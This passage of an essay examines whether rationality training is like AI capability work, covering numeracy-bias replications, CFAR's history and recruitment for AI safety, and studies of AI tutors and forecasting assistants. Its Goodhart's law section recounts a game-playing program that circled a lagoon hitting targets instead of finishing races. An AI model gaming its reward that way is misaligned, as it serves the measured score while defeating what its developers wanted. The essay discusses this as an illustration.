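Better reasoning can change people's values, but it isn't guaranteed to improve them. A man might hate a neighbouring family all his life because he believes their grandfather cheated his, then find the old contract and learn that nobody cheated anyone. If his hatred fades, better evidence has changed what he wants. One could say that revenge was never his final goal and that he really wanted justice, but he might not have been able to say which he wanted before he read the contract. Another man might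 have read it and gone on hating the family.

### Whether clever people reason more fairly

If fair reasoning were just a matter of capability, people with more ability should show less bias. Psychologists have tested this mostly on politics.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked why the public stays divided over risks when good scientific evidence is easy to find. One possible answer is that people don't understand the evidence. Another is that they understand it well enough but protect beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

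Their experiment used a problem that most people get wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a worked version with invented figures:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84%), so the result favours gun control. Comparing only the counts, 223 and 107, makes gun control appear to increase crime because more of the cities had it.

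Kahan and colleagues gave a problem of this kind to 1,111 American adults whose numeracy (skill and readiness in using numbers) they had already tested. Some saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw the same numbers labeled as results for a skin cream. They also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban or cream worked and sometimes that it made things worse. Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer.

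When the problem was about a skin cream, the most numerate people did much better than everyone else, whatever their politics. When it was about a handgun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

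Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people stop at the tempting answer when they like it and work through the fractions when they don't. They also argued that this can serve the individual's interests. One citizen's mistake about gun control has no effect on crime, but she may lose the trust of friends and colleagues if she disagrees with them. On this account, she is skilled at pursuing her own goals, which don't include forming accurate beliefs about guns, and teaching her more statistics would make her better at defending her side. Kahan and colleagues concluded that better reasoning skills, though valuable, would not end such conflicts, and that the remedy would be to stop positions on factual questions from becoming signs of group loyalty.

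This result would strongly support the commenter's first position if it were secure, but later studies have mostly failed to confirm it. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found political bias but no sign that it was greater in numerate people. When they made people consider competing interpretations of the data, the numerate were more likely to choose the correct one, even if it was unwelcome. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research project, discusses whether this was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 people problems about immigration policy and found that the more numerate were no more polarised than the rest.

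Persson and colleagues published a replication in 2021, having preregistered their method and analysis before they collected the data. Some later researchers call it unsuccessful, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list it among three studies with mixed results, alongside six failures and one independent success, in Australia.

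The original researchers had suggested that failed replications used small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered test on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the sample was good enough. Across five topics, including gun control, health care and taxation, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people were more accurate by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate a bias of 2 points, the reverse of the original finding, although that difference could be due to chance.

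These studies give little reason to think that teaching people statistics will make them more partisan or make them fair. In the 2023 results, numerate people got more answers right but still favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reached a similar conclusion about intelligence in a separate line of research. Their review, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), found that intelligence has very little to do with how strongly people show myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what they already think.

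In one of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was real and described the Ford. Students with higher intelligence scores showed just as much bias as the others. Most of this research used university students, whose scores cover a narrow range, which can hide a relationship between intelligence and bias. Even so, several of the correlations were zero.

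Intelligence does help people set aside their own opinions when experimenters explicitly tell them to. Stanovich, West and Toplak infer that intelligent people can reason impartially but often don't notice when they need to. This suggests that a rationality course could teach students to recognise those moments without an experimenter's warning. Raising a student's general ability would not supply that habit, so this part of rationality training is less like capability research than the commenter first supposed.

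Ability and motive also interact more than the example of the manager suggests. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found that people's first conclusions on a politically charged numerical problem followed their ideology, but that the bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version. A hard problem leaves more room for mistakes that suit one's views, so teaching the manager to calculate, or giving him a clearer spreadsheet, might make it harder for him to deceive himself.

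### Whether better reasoning improves conduct

The experiments on numeracy and myside bias do not test Salamon's suggestion that better reasoning improves ethical conduct. They measured participants' existing abilities and recorded their answers to questions, but did not train them to reason or check how they treated other people afterwards.

A direct test would be slow but simple. CFAR or a similar organisation could choose 200 students by lot from 400 applicants. A year later, researchers who didn't know who had attended could compare the two groups on behaviour that other people can observe, such as whether they had kept promises to colleagues or admitted mistakes at work. Salamon cited no trial of this kind.

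Learning to reason better could plausibly make people behave better or worse. People often excuse bad behaviour by persuading themselves that it does no harm, and someone who can no longer do this may find it harder to behave badly. But self-deception also restrains some people. A manager who wants his bonus might act more boldly once he saw how easy the auditors were to fool. Salamon's claim is easier to defend because she included the ability to care among the things that training would improve. If a course makes people care more about others, they will probably behave better, but that would not show that reasoning was responsible.

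### Where people and AI systems differ

Even where the same description fits both kinds of training, people and AI systems differ in ways that affect what a teacher or developer should do.

- People start with human values. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small cluster among the possible ones, so that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with values like ours. Language models complicate this picture because they learn from human writing and may pick up some human values from it, but nobody has to hope for that with a student.
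- A person has limited power. She has one body and one working life, and her employer, her neighbours and the courts can all stop her. A course may make her somewhat better at getting what she wants. An AI system that surpassed people at nearly everything might be very hard to stop.
- Nobody can copy or rewrite a person. Advanced software agents, as Bostrom notes, might duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills. A developer can test a change on a copy and throw the copy away if it goes wrong, but a mistake that gets through will be in every copy the developer releases. An instructor has only a few days with an adult who has been forming habits for decades.
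- People consent to training. A student chooses the course, can argue with the teacher and can go home. A developer sets an AI system's goals before there is anyone to ask.

Consent also affects what alignment means. Developers try to make AI systems pursue what the developers intend, but an instructor who tried to do the same with students would be indoctrinating them. In a rationality course, the student's own intentions are the ones that matter, so the alignment it can properly offer is the internal kind that Salamon described.

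Shared values and limited power make it much safer to add capability to a person than to a machine. A college can reasonably teach statistics to anyone who enrols without asking what each student wants it for. Some students will use it badly, but other people can usually limit the damage. An AI developer would be reckless to take the same approach with a very powerful system. So even if the commenter's first position were correct and rationality training were purely capability work, it would not carry the same dangers as capability work on AI.

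### Goodhart's law

Both fields share one practical problem, known as Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Salamon's hope for combining the two fields depended on avoiding this. She worried that people would pursue power, control, persuasion or the appearance of progress instead of real progress.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for its score, which the game based on hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than human players usually did. The score had been a reasonable measure of skill for people trying to win.

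A rationality course can go wrong in the same way with calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose an instructor gives her students 100 statements, half of them true, and rewards good calibration. A student can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50% likely to be true" every time, without knowing anything about which statements are true.

The instructor can use a better measure, the Brier score. The score for each answer is (p − x)², where p is the probability the student gives and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The student who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so this measure rewards knowledge. But if students may choose their own questions, they can get close to zero by saying they are 99% sure that Paris is in France.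 To prevent this, the instructor has to choose the questions herself.

The one difference between the student and the boat program is that she knows what the score is for, while the program had no aim beyond the points. If she came to the course to think better, she has a reason not to cheat. But her good intentions won't help if the instructor has picked the wrong target. An instructor who judges the course by how many students come to share her opinions will tend to teach in ways that produce agreement, and she can't tell from the number who agree whether any of them reason better.

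## What happened when rationality training was used to serve AI safety

CFAR is the main practical test of whether rationality training can serve AI safety. The hope behind it depended on a chain of causes:

1. Workshops make people better thinkers.
2. Better thinkers judge the risk from AI more accurately.
3. People who judge the risk accurately do better research on it.
4. Better research makes AI safer.

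Small differences at each step have a large effect on the result. Suppose 2,000 people attend workshops and each step works for half the people who reach it. Then 1,000 become better thinkers, 500 judge AI risk well, 250 do better research, and 125 do research that makes AI safer. If each step works for only one in ten, the numbers fall to 200, 20, 2 and probably none. CFAR could therefore run excellent workshops and still do almost nothing for AI safety, so each step needs its own evidence.

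### Eight years of workshops

CFAR hoped to help a tiny field. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) estimates that when she started working on AI risk in 2008, perhaps twenty people were working on it, the equivalent of about five full-time. Even a dozen good recruits would have made a great difference. Salamon worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and wanted it to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less cut off from everyone around them.

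In those years CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, as Salamon reported in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Total attendance was about 1,900, counting repeat attendees once for each programme. The usual price was $3,900.

Most of the techniques had nothing to do with AI. In goal factoring, a student lists the aims behind something she does and looks for a better way to meet each one. If she hates her gym but goes for exercise and company, she might cycle to work and join a choir instead. In another exercise, she must work on a problem for five timed minutes before calling it impossible. In double crux, two people who disagree look for the real causes of each other's beliefs and for evidence that would interest them both.

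Most donations, however, came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they expected it to help in some other way. A significant share of the fees came from members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They had heard that a workshop would make them better at this. A student might want help choosing a career, while a donor wanted an effect on AI. When those aims conflicted, CFAR had a financial reason to favour the donor.

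In *CFAR's 2025/6 Updates and Fundraiser*, CFAR (2025) claims a significant role in forming the rationality and AI safety communities. Salamon mentions guests who went to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. But recruitment can skip most of the chain, because a programmer who befriends MIRI researchers at a workshop may get a job there without thinking any better than before.

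### The turn to AI safety in 2016

On 3 December 2016, Salamon made CFAR's interest in AI official in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She announced that CFAR would concentrate on the small groups of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and that it cared about AI in particular. She argued that poor collective reasoning held this work back more than a shortage of supporters did.

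Suppose a hundred people agree that AI could be dangerous, but they are all following a research plan with a hidden flaw. Persuading another hundred to join them would double the effort spent on the flawed plan, while teaching one of the original hundred to notice the flaw could redirect everybody.

Salamon therefore promised that CFAR would try to improve people's accuracy and not just spread a message. It would also give people all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if CFAR thought some of it would mislead them. A commenter gave the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat would have to tell him everything relevant she knew, including the evidence against her own position.

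The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011. The lawyer argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that view, and students would miss the rest. CFAR would also lose the ideas of people who thought differently, however honest its staff were. And it would find it hard to tell whether it was failing, because progress on AI risk can't be counted the way secured warheads can. Someone who works against nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a single warhead knows that the work is going badly.

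The lawyer did not want CFAR to give up on AI. But they thought it would gain little, and could lose a good deal, by running four seminars a quarter for AI researchers instead of two for researchers and two for the general public. They concluded that training people to reason and teaching AI researchers work against each other, and that separate organisations should do them.

CFAR replied that it would keep its general workshops and put about as much work into developing them as before. It valued an independent rationality community because people doing varied things added to the art of rationality and kept its practitioners honest. It also still needed the workshop fees. It was encouraging former students to run their own events and preparing a course for instructors.

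A supporter of the change, who did not claim to speak for CFAR, made a stronger case for specialising. When all members of a group know that the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on one another. This is impossible in a group that claims to have no favourite cause. The supporter added that anyone who missed a neutral organisation could start one, probably with CFAR's help. One donor promised to fund such an organisation more generously than they had funded CFAR, and said they would give CFAR no more money.

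Better coordination would help AI safety, but it doesn't address the lawyer's worry about the teaching. A group whose members rely on one another's commitment has even less reason to welcome a technique that makes people doubt the cause. CFAR's decision to keep teaching the public addressed the worry better, although it also weakened the claim that the organisation needed a single focus.

Other commenters asked whether AI experts needed this training at all. One argued that anyone who has mastered a hard subject must already use their intelligence well. Another replied with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped identify the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Kahneman was writing a textbook on judgement with a team that expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a colleague how similar teams had done, he learned that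 about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team disregarded this and took eight more years.

The story shows that expertise in a subject, even the subject of error, doesn't guarantee good judgement about one's own work. But as a third commenter noticed, it also gives a reason to doubt rationality training. If Kahneman could not use his own discovery, a weekend course may not help anybody else to use it. Kahneman might still have been less prone to the planning fallacy than he would otherwise have been. The same commenter pointed out that if CFAR could reliably reduce the fallacy, it could make a lot of money by teaching software companies.

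### Why alignment grew and the art did not

About a year and a half later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018) a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made the least progress on rationality itself. He wrote that AI alignment had become a developing scientific field and that effective altruism was large, professional and rich. Apart from cognitive scientists, who were working on a slightly different project, he said the art of rationality consisted of "a couple of people writing blog posts."

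Alignment research grew quickly while rationality training did not, which is some evidence against the claim that the two are one project. Rationality training may still have been useful to alignment, because CFAR may have supplied some of the people who made the field grow. Alexander was also describing the size and standing of alignment research, which can increase without making AI safer.

Alexander suggested that rationalists had already made the easy discoveries and had moved away from practice. A fencer learns a little theory, then repeats the same lunge a thousand times. Alexander hoped that arguing about hard public questions, such as the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality, could provide similar practice. Readers have to decide how far to trust an expert, how much to allow for the expert's bias and what to do when the data conflict with a persuasive theory. But most public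 controversies never produce a clear result, whereas a fencer finds out at once whether a parry worked. Alexander thought that people could refine their intuitions by revisiting the controversies that eventually get settled.

### Salamon's account of each step

*Comment reply* (2022) also focuses on feedback. In it, Salamon tried to explain why CFAR made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art that helps people with problems such as AI risk. Her explanation covers every step in the chain, but she called it personal guesswork and mostly limited it to her own part.

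It is hard to say whether the workshops made people better thinkers, because CFAR mostly judged its classes by other signs. It considered a class successful if staff found it convincing, if students liked it and seemed changed by it, and if staff approved of the changes, including at follow-ups months or years later. CFAR gave much less weight to whether the class helped anybody make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world. To guard against this, Yudkowsky had recommended that teachers of rationality also do something difficult in another field, and that nobody respect them more for the teaching than for the other work. CFAR did not have enough of this in practice.

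Salamon thinks most attempts to supply it fail because of incentives. For example, one instructor might spend six months finding out whether her class helps chemists design experiments, while another revises his class every week to suit what students enjoy. By the end of the year, his class would be more popular and their colleagues would be copying it.

The students' own goals were not much of a test either. Someone who wants to speak better in public or get ahead at work can feel she is making progress when she has only become better at influencing other people, or herself. It is harder to fool yourself about whether a mathematical proof is valid or a table's legs are even.

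Some participants do report lasting benefits. A commenter on *Comment reply* wrote that CFAR's workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, but that they would be surprised if this had happened to most participants. Apart from CFAR's study of its alumni's own lives, the evidence for the first step is mostly testimony. Salamon acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had tested most of CFAR's material in randomised trials.

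As a way to get from better thinking to better judgement about AI risk, Salamon described "internal double crux", a technique she had invented. It came from the way mathematicians read textbooks. A mathematician may accept that a proof is sound but still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they argue with themselves until they do. In internal double crux, a person holds a similar conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they actually expect to happen. Salamon led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real.

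She meant it to improve people's reasoning, but she gave it a prominent place in workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She later guessed that it often let the more verbal part of a person's mind overpower the less verbal part, even when the verbal part was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burnt out while working on AI safety and was afraid of going back. After a session with her, he happily reported that the worry had gone. He returned to the work and burnt out badly again about a year later.

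You can't tell whether a course improves people's reasoning from how many of them come to agree with it. A fairer test would be whether the exercise also left some worried people less worried about AI, and whether those who changed their minds turned out to be right on checkable questions. Salamon did not report such results.

There is some evidence that rationality training helped research. Salamon wrote that programmes meant to help MIRI's researchers were sometimes fruitful, and that thinking about AI in turn improved understanding of how to reason. This is one of the few signs that the two fields helped each other. Focusing, a technique developed by the philosopher Eugene Gendlin, gained standing through research. The thinker attends to a vague sense that something is wrong with an idea until she can say what it is. In 2025 Salamon gave the example of Edward Kmett, who took CFAR's class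 on Focusing for research and then made a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for a while. These cases are promising, but Salamon chose them from memory and had no comparison with researchers who never took a class.

Salamon had hoped that fear of an AI catastrophe would force her to find techniques that really worked. But nobody at CFAR could observe whether better research led to safer AI, and learning whether a technique had made AI safer would take far too long. Instructors could see within days whether a guest admired the staff or was considering a career in AI safety, and these quicker signals shaped the teaching.

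Between 2018 and 2020 CFAR ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI was keeping some of its research private, so guests could not judge it directly. Salamon wanted them to see how well MIRI's people thought and to draw their own conclusions. But she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet about her own views when they might look foolish or differed from MIRI's, and chose classes partly to impress. She had told herself that she was showing people true evidence, but she was choosing what to show them in order to win their trust.

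All this supports the view that mixing the two aims corrupts both. Recruitment shifts the teaching towards persuasion. AI safety then gains people who tend to defer to its leaders and are less able to notice a flaw in a shared plan. CFAR had promised in 2016 to develop that ability. One commenter on *Comment reply* thought the setting made matters worse, because they considered the San Francisco Bay Area the best place in the world for people who seek influence or money for persuasion.

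But AI safety can't be the whole explanation. Salamon thinks that nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s has had much the same problem, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Students want to please their teachers, and teachers like to be admired. Another commenter suggested that CFAR's task may have been too hard, perhaps because few people had the right qualities to begin with or because the training takes ten years to show results. The commenter who blamed the Bay Area also thought CFAR had got quite far, and Salamon agreed that it had done some good, including double crux and the friendships people made.

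### The restart

Salamon changed her mind about CFAR's approach in 2020, and the organisation went quiet for about five years, apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In September 2025 it announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the material came from the old workshops. The staff all work very part-time, and participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on their income. Salamon also asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality" because it no longer wanted to imply that it was the only one.

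The larger change was to the purpose of the workshops. Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* that CFAR no longer plans its work backwards from the goals of recruiting people for AI safety or improving AI policy. She said her own motives were related to AI safety in a complicated way and promised a separate post about them. Guests should now come because the subject interests them, and continue only if they like the results they can see in the near and medium term.

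Salamon gave three reasons for this rule. First, people learn more from their own mistakes. A chess player who makes the moves that look best to her finds out what was wrong with her thinking when her opponent exploits them, but she learns less from playing a friend's moves because the reasoning behind them wasn't hers. Second, Salamon fears that guests who get used to following strange instructions for a distant benefit, such as reducing AI risk, will be easy for a cult leader to exploit. Third, she suspects that when people give an organisation effort and money but can't judge the results, it risks developing ideas, or attracting people, that use up those resources and contribute nothing. CFAR's own staff had often worked more than 60 hours a week in the hope of long-term effects that they could not observe.

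Giving up the AI argument also meant giving up a reason to donate. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and expected these costs for 2026:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Its venue in Bodega Bay, after rentals and savings | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | about $130,600 |
| Developing new classes | $25,000 |

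The total is roughly $250,000 to $280,000. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, so fees did not yet cover even the cost of the teaching. Salamon wrote that if CFAR could not pay its way on the new terms, she would close it rather than return to the old ones. CFAR's finances are therefore now a rough test of how much people value this training for its own sake.

The restart has also raised the question of how CFAR now differs from other personal growth courses. A guest from 2018 had come to believe that emotional blocks are the main cause of bad decisions, and listed several retreats that try to remove them. Salamon answered that she wants to combine attention to feelings with careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs, and that most such retreats are far worse at that reasoning. She expected to be able to explain this more clearly in about six months.

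CFAR scheduled another workshop in the Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026 and hoped it would feel like a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality. The announcement mentions only the two pilots as predecessors, so CFAR was apparently behind on its plan to hold four workshops that year.

### Duncan Sabien's warning

Duncan Sabien did not welcome the return. He worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. In the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going.

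Sabien argued that workshop guests are vulnerable because they spend several days away from home examining their problems and goals with strangers, under higher-status instructors. He wrote that he had seen some staff put their own agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of the guests' interests. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. That still allows for problems in up to 95 of 1,900 attendances, so many satisfied guests would not refute his claim.

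He described no specific incidents and said that constraints prevented him from being clearer. He acknowledged that he had not dealt with CFAR since 2019 and could not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like. Another commenter replied that readers need details to judge such a charge, and that nobody can answer an unstated one.

Salamon rejected Sabien's account of her and her colleagues. She said that she had always felt a duty of care, and had generally told guests when she had plans for them, such as recruiting them for AI safety. When someone pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, she accepted that this might be true. She admitted instead that CFAR had damaged the way groups reason by encouraging people to adopt a common story. She also said that she had harmed some people by working on parts of their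 minds that could not cope with outside pressure, though most of them were not guests at the ordinary workshops. She expected to do less of this now that she no longer treated AI risk as a constant emergency.

A person who had helped run the recruitment workshops largely supported her. They wrote that MIRI's purpose was explicit and stated on the website. But about a quarter of the programme was Circling, an intimate form of group conversation, and staff who had spent days in personal talks with a guest might then decide quickly in a meeting that the guest was not good enough. They felt this could seem callous, but knew of no guest whom the staff had exploited or treated badly.

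Readers can't tell from these comments whether anyone abused their position. But both sides agree that the people who encouraged guests at the recruitment workshops to confide in them were also assessing those guests for jobs. This was a problem in the workshops' design, and using separate staff for the two tasks would have removed much of it.

Another commenter asked why rationality workshops sometimes precede psychosis. Salamon knew of two manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendees. She also knew of one in someone CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended. Without knowing how many people had been accepted but not yet attended, nobody can tell whether the workshops raise the risk. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to consult a psychiatrist first.

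### Whether the community helped AI companies

Rationality training could also have worked against AI safety. People who learn that AI may soon become extremely powerful might decide to invest in it or build it. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon refers to the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies" and hopes that teaching guests to judge results for themselves may help to correct it. She offers no evidence in that piece that the tendency exists.

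In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who found its emphasis on safety convincing. Joe Carlsmith has written about his move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded AI safety. In these cases, money and talent moved from people concerned about AI risk to a company building advanced AI, but neither case shows that CFAR's workshops played a part.

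They also don't show that the effect was harmful. Shaping a model's character may make it safer and may also make it a better product, which brings in money for the next model. Critics inside the community point out that many AI safety researchers work or have worked at AI companies and so stand to profit from faster progress. That gives these researchers a motive to view the companies' work favorably, but it doesn't prove that they do. Members have also had a reason other than money for not campaigning against these companies. Public shaming would do the most damage to the firms most responsive to it, and could leave AI development to the others.

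The claim that CFAR itself sped up AI is therefore still conjecture. To test it, someone would have to trace the later careers of CFAR's attendees and compare them with those of people who applied at the same time but did not attend. Many attendees were already programmers or mathematicians living near the companies in question, and some would have gone to work there even if they had never heard of rationality training.

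## How AI helps and harms human reasoning

CFAR hoped that better human reasoning would make AI safer. AI research also produces tools that change how people think, and some early computer scientists intended their work to do this.

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two used the same measure of noise. He spent several hours converting the figures and then got his answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself.

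Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the calculating, plotting and searching. He also wanted computers to help with problems that nobody had yet formulated. He expected machines to eventually surpass the human brain at most things, and wrote that the partnership before then might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart listed four things that extend what people can do with their natural abilities: artefacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person and her tools together, as one system. One of his examples was an architect who designs a house on a screen and learns from the computer that a window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The computer does the geometry, but the architect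 has to know that glare can blind drivers and is worth checking for.

Engelbart treated teaching people to think and designing computers as one project. But its aim was to make people more effective, which is different from making a powerful AI system safe.

### A tutor for planning

The most direct use of AI research in rationality training comes from a group that includes Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who wrote the resource-rational formula. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a computer tutor that gives people feedback on how they reach a decision, whereas ordinary feedback covers only what they decided.

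To make planning visible, the researchers first turned it into a game. The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Every location hides a gain or a loss, and before moving, the player can click on a location to reveal its amount for $1 of game money. The amounts are small at the first step (up to $4 either way), larger at the second (up to $8) and largest at the third, where each location holds −$48, −$24, +$24 or +$48. The clicks show which consequences the player considers, and in what order.

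The researchers then computed the best way to plan. They treated each click as a decision with its own value, Q(b, c), where b is what the player knows so far and c is the click. Q is the amount she can expect to end up with if she makes that click and plans perfectly afterwards, counting the cost of clicking. The cost of a poor click is the difference between its value and that of the best one available:

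loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Suppose a simpler web has only two routes, and the player may look at one location, which costs $1, before she chooses. If she looks at the end of the first route, half the time she finds a gain, which averages $36, and takes that route. Otherwise she takes the second route, which is worth $0 on average. Her look is worth 0.5 × $36 − $1 = $17. If she looks at the first step instead, the average gain is only $3, and the look is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so looking in the wrong place loses her $16.50 on average.

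In the real game, the best strategy is to look at the ends of the routes first and, on finding +$48, to go there without checking anything else. When a player clicked in a poor place, the tutor highlighted the locations she should have inspected and made her wait, with longer waits for larger losses. If she moved without any planning, she had to wait 42 seconds.

After training, everybody played without feedback. The scores below run from 0 (choosing routes at random) to 100 (the best strategy or a close approximation).

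| Test after training | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves only | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A longer flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The flight-planning game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A road trip with hotel prices to look up | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

On the same game, the tutor's students beat those without feedback by 0.59 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The advantage persisted on a harder game and after a day's delay. The tutor also worked in a separate experiment on a web where distant rewards were no larger than near ones and the best strategy was much less obvious.

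The road trip was the hardest test of transfer. Players had to find a cheap route that ended in any city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities, so checking the destination first again helped. The tutor's students did only 0.18 standard deviations better than people without feedback, and their lead over people who had received feedback on their moves could have been due to chance. Before the test, the experimenters had also given them a strong hint by telling them that the spider game was a metaphor for life and asking how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues think transfer in the real world would probably be weaker still, because having both tasks in the same online experiment made it easier to see that they were related.

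In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a good habit without learning when to use it, and Callaway and colleagues want that problem solved before anybody releases such tutors to the public. They also suggest avoiding the transfer problem by giving people feedback during their real work. For instance, a recruiter's software might point out that he looks at applicants' gender before their qualifications. This could well improve his decisions, but the software would be a permanent aid, and he might go back to his old habits in a job without it.

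The tutor is good evidence that AI research can help rationality training. The mathematics of Q comes from research on sequential decisions and machine learning, and the feedback adapts a method for making robots learn faster. But the benefit went only one way, since nothing in these experiments made an AI system safer.

### Forecasting with an assistant

A language model can help people make a decision without teaching them anything. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the price of a dollar in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. The final sample was 991 people in three groups. The first group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to forecast well by starting from how similar cases had turned out and then adjusting. The second had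 the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that refused to give forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's. With the deliberately biased assistant, errors were 28% smaller, and the difference between the two assistants could have been due to chance. Without one of the six questions, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The exact percentages are unreliable because dropping that one question reverses which assistant helped more.

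The assistant helped even though it was biased. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its forecast was nearly six times too high, but that can still improve on a guess that is a hundred times too high. Most people have little idea whether the answer is in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands, and some guesses in this study were wrong by enormous factors.

Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help weak forecasters most and to make everyone's forecasts so similar that the group's average became less accurate. Their data did not consistently support either prediction.

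AI also quickly got better at forecasting without human help. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median forecast of a human crowd and not significantly better than random guessing. By 2024, AI forecasts came close to human performance when researchers combined the forecasts of several models or let a model look up information. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to how people and AI compare today.

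As AI forecasts get better, they become harder for a person to improve. Suppose an AI has an average Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better, and a woman working alone scores 0.20. If she adjusts the AI's forecasts and scores 0.15, the AI has helped her, but her adjustments have made its forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a medical study in which combining human and AI judgement did not improve diagnosis. A trial that compares aided people only with unaided people can't detect this problem because it doesn't test the AI alone.

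### Performance with the aid and skill without it

Callaway and colleagues measured what people had learned by testing them with the tutor switched off. Schoenegger and colleagues tested people while they could still use the assistant, so their results show how well people did with help.

Imagine that 100 trainee analysts forecast with an AI for a year while another 100 forecast alone. At the end of the year, the first group averages 0.15 and the second 0.20. Both groups then work without AI for a month, and the second group still averages 0.20.

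| First group's score without AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | They learned from the AI |
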